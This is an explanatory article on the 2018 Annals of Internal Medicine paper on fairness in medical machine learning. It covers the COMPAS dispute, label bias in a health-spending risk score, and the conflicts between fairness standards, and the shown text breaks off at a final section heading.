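# "Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity": the 2018 Annals paper by Rajkomar, Hardt, Howell, Corrado and Chin

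## The debate over fair algorithms before 2018 and the paper's authors

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018) is an article by Alvin Rajkomar, Michaela Hardt, Michael Howell, Greg Corrado and Marshall Chin about how computer models that learn from medical records can widen or narrow health gaps between groups of patients. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a journal of the American College of Physicians, published it online on 4 December 2018 and in print on 18 December (volume 169, pages 866 to 872). Four of the authors worked at Google and the fifth, Chin, at the University of Chicago. They wrote about health equity, the absence of unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups. They focused especially on protected groups, which are populations that have experienced human or structural bias in the past and that a model might harm.

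Rajkomar, Hardt, Howell, Corrado and Chin joined a debate over fair algorithms that had become heated in criminal justice. It centered on a few error rates that apply to any model that sorts people by risk, whether in a jail or on a hospital ward.

### How a model turns records into alerts

A hospital may want early warning when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. A programmer could write the rules by hand, such as calling a nurse if the breathing rate passes a certain number. In machine learning, the computer works out the rule from past cases instead. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind, trained on 901,491 admissions to hospitals in Illinois. Each admission had up to 97 features, the pieces of information about a patient that a model uses to make a prediction, including age, heart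 rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and nurses' entries. Each also had a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. In this case, the label was whether the patient soon afterwards died on the ward or went to intensive care. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then gives a score from 0 to 100 to new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known.

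A score affects care only after the hospital picks a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert or assigns a resource. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran eCARTv5 on the records of 362,926 past stays at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of those stays, or 4.6%, the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care. That 4.6% is the base rate, the share of a group that has a given condition or outcome.

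With the threshold at 94, the model would have raised an alert in 73,761 stays and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 deteriorations. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, was 84%. The other 59,772 alerts were false alarms, so its false-positive rate, the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, was 17%. Since most patients never deteriorate, false alarms still outnumbered true ones by about four to one. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, was only 19%.

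Raising the threshold to 97 cuts the false alarms to 33,971 and increases the predictive value to 27%, but the model also misses another 1,278 patients who are getting worse. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with making an unnecessary bedside visit, which the statistics don't measure.

A hospital can calculate the same rates separately for Black and white patients, or for women and men. If the rates differ, someone has to decide which differences are unfair. That question became a public dispute in 2016.

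### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to courts and jails. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail. The software rated their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and the county used the ratings mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged in its investigation *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants. It described its method separately in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

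ProPublica's reporters had obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. To compare errors they kept 7,214 pretrial defendants with two years of follow-up, and they counted every rating above "low", meaning 5 or more, as higher risk. Their counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
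| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom the score rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the score's errors. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk, and about three times as likely when only the top ratings, 8 to 10, were counted. White defendants who did reoffend had more often been rated low risk than Black defendants who did.

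Northpointe, which built the score, applied a different measure to the same data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argued that a rating meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of those flagged in each group went on to reoffend. The table roughly supports this. The remaining gap of four points runs against ProPublica's charge, since flagged white defendants were slightly less likely to reoffend than flagged Black defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), likewise concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown the score to be biased.

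Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University then re-examined the Broward County data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and found that both sides' figures were correct. The predictive values were about equal at the cut-offs that mattered, but the error rates differed widely at every plausible cut-off, including the stricter one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. When base rates differ between two groups, any imperfect score with equal predictive values, not just COMPAS, must have unequal error rates. Other researchers reached related results at about the same time.

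That shifted the debate from arithmetic to ethics. A defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the false-positive rate, while a judge using the rating cares about its predictive value. Chouldechova likewise called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Both camps measured reoffending by new arrests, which is a weakness because arrests depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. ProPublica itself cited researchers in a Canadian study who had raised the possibility that bias within the justice system distorts the measurement of "true" recidivism. Hospital records have the same problem, because they show what clinicians diagnosed and ordered, which is not always what the patient had or needed.

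### Medicine's position in 2018

By then medical models were growing quickly in scale. In May 2018, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues reported in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* on models that used patients' entire charts, including free-text notes. Michaela Hardt, Howell and Corrado were also on the team. Earlier models built from electronic records had used a median of 27 variables. The new models drew on 216,221 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Chicago, with about 46.9 billion data points in all.

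The models predicted deaths in hospital, unplanned readmissions, long stays and final diagnoses. Using data from the first 24 hours after admission, the model for deaths had a 95% chance at one hospital and a 93% chance at the other of ranking a patient who died above one who survived, compared with 85% and 86% for a conventional 28-factor score. Clinicians would have had to examine seven or eight flagged patients to find one who would die, compared with 14 or 15 using the conventional score. These results came from past records. The team cautioned that better predictions would not automatically improve care, and that only prospective trials could show whether they did.

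A model trained on whole medical records also learns any differences in how hospitals have treated different patients. Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018) raised this concern in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, published a few months before the *Annals* article, which cites them. They described three sources of bias: missing data, groups too small to learn from, and errors of diagnosis or measurement. For example, data can be missing because poor patients and immigrants more often get care from several institutions. A tool that looks for a certain number of visits with a given diagnosis will miss people whose visits are spread across separate systems. A 2017 review they cite found that only 54% of studies building prediction models from health records had accounted for missing data. Their warning was based on related research and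 not on measurements of harm from any model in use.

On 14 June 2018 the American Medical Association, the main physicians' organisation in the United States, announced its first policy on AI in *AMA Passes First Policy Recommendations on Augmented Intelligence* (2018). The policy, which uses the association's preferred term "augmented intelligence", covers transparency, privacy and the training of doctors, among other subjects. The association also committed to promoting systems whose makers look for bias and which avoid "introducing or exacerbating health care disparities", including during tests on vulnerable populations.

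Rajkomar, Hardt and their co-authors quoted that clause and read it as a promise to do no harm. They also wanted health care organisations and policymakers to design and use machine learning so that it actively reduces disparities. Much research on disparities had studied the prejudices of individual clinicians, but they pointed to how institutions work. Zoning laws, discriminatory mortgage lending and the placing of public housing concentrated Black city-dwellers in inferior homes, and poor health followed. On this view, a hospital can do harm without anyone there intending it. Managers who ask a model only for efficiency may get it at the expense of the patients who were already worst off. Rajkomar, Chin and Hardt (2018) wrote that "in many cases, we do not want the future to look like the past" in a different abstract for the article, which appears on Google's research site.

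The contrast with the American Medical Association is slightly overstated, because another clause of its 2018 policy already committed it to press for "equitable use of and access to" AI in health care. Still, avoiding new disparities is a different duty from reducing old ones, and a hospital could do the first while leaving every existing gap unchanged. The association has since added the stronger aim. Its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that reprints the relevant policies, includes both the unchanged 2018 text and a 2024 policy that calls for developers to focus on "promoting health equity" as well as on mitigating bias.

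Rajkomar and colleagues spend little time defending the stronger duty. They assume that society values health equity, citing the federal government's Healthy People 2020 goals, and note that justice is one of the four classic principles of medical ethics. Their seven-page paper contains no full reply to the view that a hospital owes each patient the most accurate prediction available and that repairing social disadvantage belongs to politics. They instead offer hospitals that accept the duty a way to act on it, drawing on distributive justice, the part of ethics concerned with how people should share benefits, burdens and resources.

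### The article and its authors

The journal published the paper as a "Special Article", and it contains no experiment or new data. The authors argue from two cases. One is a thought experiment about an intensive-care warning model, much like eCARTv5, with African Americans as the protected group. The other is a model for predicting which patients will go home soonest, taken from an episode at the University of Chicago. They add a glossary of biases, three standards of fairness and a table of recommendations that runs from a model's design to its monitoring in use. Such cases can show how harm might arise, but evidence of how often it does, and of whether the recommended checks prevent it, has to come from other people's studies.

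Rajkomar is a physician who then held posts at both Google and the University of California, San Francisco. Michaela Hardt, who has a doctorate, and Howell, a physician with a master's degree in public health, were at Google. So was Corrado, a researcher with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, who had co-founded the company's Google Brain team in 2011 and has since led its work on AI for health. Chin, also a physician with a public health degree, had the longest record of work on health disparities. The grants listed in the article came from sources including a diabetes research centre in Chicago and two foundation programmes, one on reducing disparities by changing how insurers pay for care and how clinics deliver it, the other on disparities in diabetes. Four of the five worked for a company that was building medical models, which is relevant to the article's optimism about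 what such models can do for patients.

According to the journal's contribution statement, Rajkomar and Michaela Hardt, who contributed equally, conceived the article and drafted it with Howell. All five critically revised it and approved the final version, and the statement lists no other contributions for Corrado or Chin. The article's views are therefore joint, and nothing in the record justifies crediting a particular argument to Corrado alone.

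Michaela Hardt, the coauthor whom Google's site lists as Mila Hardt, is not Moritz Hardt, the fairness theorist. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro wrote the 2016 paper that introduced equalized odds, which requires groups to have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate. The *Annals* authors cite that paper and thank Moritz Hardt in their acknowledgments, among more than a dozen people who commented on the work.

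## How a medical model can harm a group of patients

### Missed patients and ignored alerts

One example in the *Annals* article is a model that alerts a rapid response team to ward patients it predicts will need intensive care within six hours. Rajkomar and colleagues suppose that its developers trained it on records with too few Black patients. The model may then be less accurate for Black patients, and the harm depends on which kind of error becomes more common and how staff respond to it.

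Low sensitivity harms patients when staff rely on the model's alerts. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 50 in each group deteriorate. A model with a sensitivity of 84% for white patients and 64% for Black patients misses 8 white patients and 18 Black patients. Before the hospital had the model, nurses and doctors would have noticed some of those 18 on their rounds. If they now wait for an alert, unaware that the model works less well for Black patients, those patients lose that safeguard. The paper's term for this is automation bias. If staff keep up their rounds and treat the alerts as an extra check, the low sensitivity may do very little harm.

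A model with a low positive predictive value for one group can also harm that group, because staff may stop trusting its alerts. For example, a model might have the same sensitivity for both groups, catching 42 of the 50 patients it should flag in each, but raise 168 false alarms for white patients and 378 for Black patients. One alert in five is then correct for white patients, and one in ten for Black patients. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong with the Black patients it flags may begin to discount those alerts, consciously or not. The paper's term for this is dismissal bias. If staff respond to only half of the alerts for Black patients, they will ignore about 21 of the 42 correct ones. A test on stored records would not detect this harm, because the model's sensitivity would still be 84% for both groups.

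Rajkomar and colleagues cite a review of automation bias and a study of alarm fatigue in intensive care as evidence for these reactions. They give no data on whether staff discount alerts more for one race than another, so that step is only a reasonable hypothesis.

### Case managers for the patients who needed them least

Chin described the background to the paper's University of Chicago case in an interview with UChicago Medicine, *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The hospital's data analysts wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. They planned to predict who could leave early and assign those patients a case manager, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge.

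The first version of the model used clinical data. Adding the patient's ZIP code made it more accurate. But people from poor or mainly Black neighborhoods tended to stay in the hospital longer, so the more accurate model would have steered case managers toward patients who were mostly white, more educated and richer.

Chin recalled that the analysts were "horrified" when they saw this. They took the problem to James Williams, the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion, and to its Diversity and Equity Committee. They worked with the committee's experts to design a local checklist for building and deploying models, and began advocating formal equity checks. Neither Chin nor the article says how much accuracy had improved, how many patients were affected or what happened to the model afterward.

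Unlike in the intensive-care case, the model here could do harm without being faulty. Patients from poorer neighborhoods did stay longer, and the ZIP code improved the predictions. The problem was the hospital's plan to use those predictions to assign case managers, which directed help to the patients with the fewest obstacles to going home. Deleting the ZIP code would have made the predictions somewhat less accurate without changing that plan. Chin suggested changing the thresholds so that groups receive case managers at equal rates. A hospital could also drop the original aim and look for patients whose discharge is likely to be delayed for reasons other than illness.

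### Thirteen biases

The article's glossary goes well beyond the two cases. It lists thirteen biases under four headings.

| Heading | Bias | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Label bias | The label means different things for different groups because health care disparities shape it |
| | Cohort bias | Developers default to traditional or easily measured groups and overlook others |
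| Training data | Minority bias | The group has too few patients for the model to learn from |
| | Missing data bias | The group's records have gaps that are not random |
| | Informativeness bias | A feature reveals less about the group, as a photograph may for melanoma on dark skin |
| | Training–serving skew | The patients or records in daily use differ from those in training |
| Interaction with clinicians | Automation bias | Staff trust predictions that are less accurate for the group |
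| | Feedback loops | Clinicians follow wrong advice and the next model learns from the result |
| | Dismissal bias | Staff stop heeding alerts that are often wrong for the group |
| | Allocation discrepancy | The model flags fewer of the group's members, who then get less help |
| Interaction with patients | Privilege bias | The model is absent where the group gets care, or needs devices the group lacks |
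| | Informed mistrust | Patients who expect bias avoid care or withhold information |
| | Agency bias | The group has no say in building or checking models |

Label bias is the hardest of these to detect from the data. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of depression in places where clinicians have systematically misdiagnosed a protected group. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients in each of two groups are depressed, but doctors have recorded the diagnosis for only 16 in one group and 10 in the other. A model that matched the records perfectly would put the average risk at 16% and 10%. It would also pass any test against those records, because they contain the same error as the training data, and adding more records from the same clinics would not correct it.

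Missing data can mislead a model in a similar way. The glossary's example is a patient in contact isolation, whose vital signs staff take less often. If the software fills the gaps with normal or earlier readings, as is common, a patient who is getting worse looks stable. Gaps concentrated in one group can push that group's predictions in one direction, whereas random gaps would mostly make predictions less precise for everyone. Chin said the university's hospital in Chicago has less complete records of poor patients because some of them also use the county hospital, an example of the split care that Gianfrancesco and colleagues described.

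In a feedback loop, the model's mistakes become training data. When a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation, the treatment given matches the treatment recommended, and the next round of training counts the match as a success. In the intensive-care case, a low score might lead staff to leave a sick patient on the ward. Unless the patient dies there, the patient will be recorded as not having needed intensive care. The model's measured accuracy can rise as staff rely on it more.

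Informed mistrust harms patients even when the model is accurate. Rajkomar and colleagues call it informed because it is grounded in historical exploitation and unethical practices. Patients who believe that a model is biased against them may avoid clinics that use it or leave things out of their medical history. They then miss care they need, and what they leave out adds to the missing data.

### Health spending as a label for illness

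Less than a year after the article appeared, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found label bias in a commercial score that hospitals and insurers were already using (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). The score selects patients for "high-risk care management", a program that offers dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

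The team obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the insurance claims used to calculate them and the patients' later health records. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the program. Everyone else "never got considered", Obermeyer explained in 2023 on the Commonwealth Fund's podcast *The Dose*.

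Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same score. These differences arose even though the developers had left race out of the features.

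The cause was the label the developers had trained the model to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. They reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. As a forecast of costs, the score was fair to both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower a year. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. An auditor who checked the score only against spending would have cleared it, much as Northpointe cleared COMPAS by checking it against arrests.

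All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of jobs and child care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system as possible causes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor and found that those with a Black doctor agreed to more of the recommended preventive care. This result fits the glossary's account of mistrust, although the trial studied doctors, not models.

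To estimate how much the label mattered, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those near the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That often-quoted figure is roughly an upper limit, because the simulation used illness counts that a hospital would not yet have when choosing patients. The team also trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions, which is nearly double the share for total cost but still well below 46.5%.

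The hospital's doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This result makes it seem less likely that clinicians would make up for a model's weakness through extra vigilance, a possibility Rajkomar and colleagues had raised.

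The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. These are calculations on past data and do not show that anyone's health improved.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reexamined the case using the synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential originals. They converted the score into a forecast of chronic conditions and compared patients with similar medical histories. Part of the racial gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records, against a third of white patients', fell in a group with hypertension and many earlier conditions. In that group the score, which was trained on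 cost, underestimated illness for both races, but by 0.61 conditions more for Black patients. A model trained on conditions left a much smaller overall gap of 0.13.

### Finding a biased label without knowing the answer

Modenesi's team could measure the problem only because the data contained a better outcome measure than cost. A developer starting from scratch first has to suspect that the label is flawed. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a calculation, AEquity, that could flag a questionable label early. It trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses and then reconstructs patients' data, and tracks how the error falls as the number of patients grows. It uses that curve to estimate how much data a model needs to learn a given group. If the estimates for Black and white patients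 with the same label are very different, the label may be grouping together people who are not alike.

The team tried this on the care-management data with 1,024 patients, half of them Black. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the two races differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale, so one group needed roughly 1.4 times as much data as the other. Among those at high risk by chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The method therefore identified the better label using 3% of the data. Among low-risk patients, though, the races differed significantly under every label.

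AEquity can also indicate which patients to collect more data from. On chest X-rays, collecting data this way narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank but accuracy fell in both groups. The care-management result showed a bias that was already well known in the field. The method can also only choose among labels that someone supplies.

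When no better label exists, researchers can try to estimate the diagnoses that doctors missed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) describes such a method and its use on chronic kidney disease. Training on the corrected data gave more accurate estimates of risk. However, patients' protected characteristics had only a small influence on whether their disease was recorded, compared with clinical factors such as diabetes. The size of label bias can evidently vary between outcomes, so developers have to measure it for each one.

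### The editorial's objection

Alongside the article, *Annals* published a response by three Stanford researchers, *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018). They shared the article's concerns but thought its scheme for classifying harms "seems difficult to implement". They noted that many of its terms have counterparts in older fields. For instance, training–serving skew is related to what clinical researchers call generalizability. They sorted the harms into two broad kinds: predictions that are less accurate for a protected group, and labels that stand in for the true outcome but reflect social inequity. Health spending, used as a label for illness, later proved to be a clear example of the second kind.

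Rajkomar and colleagues' main objection was that a list of biases doesn't show whether a difference between groups is unfair, because that depends on its cause. They imagine a model meant to spare cancer patients futile treatment by withholding further therapy from those it predicts will die soon. Suppose patients from certain minorities have historically survived for less time, so the model recommends stopping their treatment more often. If their tumors are genetically resistant to the therapy, stopping may be right. If their doctors treated them poorly in the past, stopping would be unfair, because the model would be recommending less care as a result of earlier poor care. Or the patients may have died sooner because they couldn't afford transport to follow-up visits or had poor care at home, which a hospital might be able to help with. The model's predictions could be identical in all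 three situations.

The editorial argues that medical researchers used to be less exposed to this problem because they built prediction models partly to understand disease. The makers of the Framingham model of heart risk used prior knowledge to choose factors such as smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure, which doctors could then treat. A machine-learning model selects whatever predicts best. It might rely on discolored teeth because they predict lung cancer better than patients' own reports of smoking, and then fail in a population with different diets or dental care.

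Goodman, Goel and Cullen concede that requiring a full causal account of every model would give up much of what machine learning offers. They rely instead on randomized trials, the usual way to test medical treatments whose workings are poorly understood. In their view, more people should be better off with the model than without it. For the sake of justice, they add that every identifiable group, and protected groups above all, should gain something, and that benefits to one group must not offset harm to another.

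Rajkomar and colleagues anticipated some of this. They advise developers to study whether health care disparities have affected the historical data and, if so, to look for alternative labels. That would have been good advice for the makers of the care-management score. It helps less with the cancer model, whose label is accurate because the patients did die. Replacing death with another outcome would not reveal that doctors had undertreated some of them, so someone would have to review the treatment histories.

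The two papers are closer on trials. The article says that a model with good results on past records must then be tested for clinical effectiveness, possibly in trials. It mentions the stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals or wards adopt a model at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. But its table of recommendations lists a formal trial only as something for hospitals to "consider" once the model is in use, while the editorial treats benefit to each group as the ultimate test.

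That test is hard to meet in practice, because a trial large enough to show an average benefit may include too few members of a small group to show whether they benefited. It is also lenient, because a model that helped Black patients a little and white patients a great deal would pass, even though it would widen the gap the paper was meant to close.

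## Three standards of fairness and the conflicts between them

A model can benefit every group of patients and still distribute the benefits unfairly. Rajkomar and colleagues propose three standards for judging fairness: equal outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation. A model that meets one standard will often fail another, so a hospital has to decide which matters most for the task.

### Outcomes, performance and allocation

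The equal outcomes standard concerns patients' health after a hospital starts using a model. In the weak form, both groups benefit by a similar amount. In the strong form, both groups benefit, but the group in worse health benefits more, which narrows the gap between them. The article's glossary gives an even stricter version, in which the model leads to equal outcomes across groups. A single model is unlikely to achieve that because housing, income and insurance also affect health.

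Rajkomar and colleagues call equal outcomes the most critical aspect of fairness, but a hospital can rarely know in advance how a model will affect patients' health. Developers can check the other two standards earlier by running the model on past records. In the table below, D = 1 means the model flags a patient, Y = 1 means the patient has the condition, and P is a probability, measured as a share of patients.

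| Standard | What must be equal across groups | When Rajkomar and colleagues prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal performance: equal sensitivity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) | Missed patients are the main harm, as in the intensive-care case |
| Equal performance: equalized odds | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) and P(D = 1 given Y = 0) | False positives also do harm, for example through unnecessary biopsies |
| Equal performance: equal positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | Staff may learn to discount one group's alerts |
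| Equal allocation | P(D = 1) | The model distributes a resource, or past bias has distorted the labels |

Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. A model might detect a disease equally well in two groups but still help one less because the recommended drug works less well in that group.

Equal allocation depends only on how many people the model flags, not on whether it is right about them. Since some illnesses are more common in one group than another, Rajkomar and colleagues say hospitals can adjust for relevant factors first. Deciding which factors are relevant is difficult. For instance, adjusting for earlier specialist visits would bring back any unfairness in who got to see a specialist.

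The paper gives the example of a model that identifies which emergency patients with chest pain need a cardiac catheterization team, who thread a tube into the heart's arteries to find blockages. The model is trained on doctors' past decisions. If they sent African American women for the procedure too rarely compared with white men, a model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would do the same. The hospital could instead lower the threshold for calling the team for African American women until the model selected patients from both groups at equal rates.

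Rajkomar and colleagues admit that the lower threshold may call out the team for more women who turn out not to need the procedure. Clinicians who share the old bias may also dismiss the extra calls, so that women who do need the procedure still miss it. They are unsure whether the model would reduce disparities, especially compared with having no model.

Changing the label would be a more direct remedy, and Gulamali and colleagues recommend it when a label misrepresents one group. The obvious new label here is whether the patient's arteries were blocked. But hospitals mostly know that only for patients they catheterized, so the label would be missing for many of the women doctors overlooked.

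### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A hospital has 1,000 patients in Group A, where 10% have a condition, and 1,000 in Group B, where 20% have it. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 90 | 80 |
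| All alerts | 170 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 67% |

The model meets equalized odds exactly but not equal positive predictive value. More than half of Group A's alerts are wrong, compared with a third of Group B's, so staff have more reason to doubt Group A's alerts. The model also fails equal allocation, because it flags 17% of Group A and 24% of Group B. That difference may not seem unfair, since Group B has twice as many sick patients. We can't tell from the table whether the groups have equal outcomes, because it doesn't show how staff responded or whether treatment worked.

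### Why the standards conflict

Let p be the base rate, TPR the sensitivity (also called the true-positive rate) and FPR the false-positive rate. A share p of the group has the condition and the model flags a share TPR of them, so correct alerts amount to p·TPR of the whole group. The remaining share, 1 − p, doesn't have the condition, and the model flags a share FPR of them, which adds (1 − p)·FPR in false alarms. Dividing correct alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value, PPV:

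PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For Group A this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. For Group B it gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The role of the base rate is easier to see in the ratio of correct alerts to false ones:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

Under equalized odds, TPR / FPR is the same for both groups, here 8. But p / (1 − p) is 1/9 for Group A and 1/4 for Group B, so the predictive values have to differ.

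Chouldechova had derived this kind of conflict algebraically and illustrated it with the COMPAS data. Rajkomar and colleagues cite that work and write that no model can satisfy both equalized odds and equal positive and negative predictive values. (The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition.) That claim is too strong, because it holds only when the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. If the base rates are the same, equal error rates produce equal predictive values, and a perfect model meets both standards whatever the base rates.

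Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, give both conditions and add that groups rarely have equal base rates and that perfect models are unattainable. The omission therefore makes little difference to most hospitals. It matters more when the base rates come from biased records. Clinics that underdiagnose one group can make equal base rates look different in the records, and better records would then remove the conflict.

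Better predictions can't reconcile equalized odds with equal allocation. In a group with base rate p, the model flags a share p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR of patients. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, these shares match only when TPR equals FPR. The model then flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, so it is useless. Even a perfect model would flag 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B, because those are the groups' base rates.

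### The cost of a lower threshold

The hospital could achieve equal allocation by lowering Group A's threshold until that group also has 240 alerts. Suppose this raises the group's sensitivity to 88% and its false-positive rate to about 17%. The model then catches eight more sick patients but also produces 62 more false alarms. Only 37% of Group A's alerts are now correct, and equalized odds no longer holds.

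Rajkomar and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their intensive-care case. Lowering the threshold for African American patients could raise the model's sensitivity for them to the level for other patients, but the extra false alarms might lead staff to ignore those patients' alerts. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what an alert leads to. Sixty-two extra bedside checks may be justified if they find eight patients who are getting worse, while 62 unnecessary biopsies may not be. Rajkomar and colleagues believe that hospitals can reach "satisfactory levels" of the fairness they want, but leave the question of how large a gap is satisfactory to clinical and ethical judgment.

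### Levelling down

A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. If sensitivity were 70% in Group A and 80% in Group B, suppressing the alerts for 20 of Group B's 200 sick patients would make it 70% in both groups without helping anyone in Group A. Rajkomar and colleagues note in a single sentence that lowering accuracy for the nonprotected group can produce equalized odds but undermines beneficence, the duty to do good for patients. They don't propose a rule against it.

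Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it is the main practice that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers start by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but requires extra scans, which is a reasonable trade. Eventually, further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. Many fairness methods would then close the gap by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which would leave more of their cancers undetected.

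This happens because most criteria require two numbers to be equal without specifying how high they should be. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the chosen model tends to raise uncertain scores in one group and lower them in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this in both. The standard reports gave only the size of the gap, which hid that one group was worse off. Their tests used well-known income and credit datasets, so they show how this happens but not how often it harms patients.

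Mittelstadt and colleagues would require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the minimum sensitivity were 80%, the developer in the example above would have to raise Group A's sensitivity to at least that level but could leave Group B's unchanged. Group A would probably get more false alarms, but no one in Group B would lose an alert.

The criticism is strongest for diagnosis, where finding one patient's cancer needn't take anything from another patient. It is weaker when a resource is scarce. With a fixed number of case managers, the University of Chicago hospital could give more of them to patients from poorer neighborhoods only by giving fewer to other patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help the worse-off group.

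### Models that work better for disadvantaged patients

Equal performance would also rule out a model that is more accurate for a disadvantaged group than for everyone else. Grote and Keeling defend such models, which they call "affirmative algorithms". Their example is a model that Pierson and colleagues trained to predict patients' own reports of knee pain from X-rays. Doctors grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s with white British patients, and the grades explain only a small part of the greater pain that Black patients report. The model, trained on a more diverse sample, explained much more of the difference.

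Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that this model is right for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients, while a doctor working alone is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients. On its own, the model fails the standard of equal performance. But if the doctor deferred to it whenever the doctor was unsure and the model's confidence was high, about 90% of patients in both groups could get the right diagnosis. In their view, a patient can complain of unfairness only about the final decision, not about the model's contribution to it. They reject the simpler plan of sending Black patients to the model and white patients to the doctor because they think patients could find it degrading.

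The 90% figure depends on both the doctor and the model accurately estimating when they are likely to be wrong. People often combine their judgment with a computer's predictions less well than that. Grote and Keeling cite an online experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who saw computer risk scores tended to judge Black defendants as riskier than the scores indicated and white defendants as less risky. The doctors who used the care-management score that Obermeyer's team studied did little to correct its bias. A hospital using an affirmative algorithm would therefore have to measure the final diagnoses in both groups, which brings this approach closer to the standard of equal outcomes.

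### Whether the standards form a theory of justice

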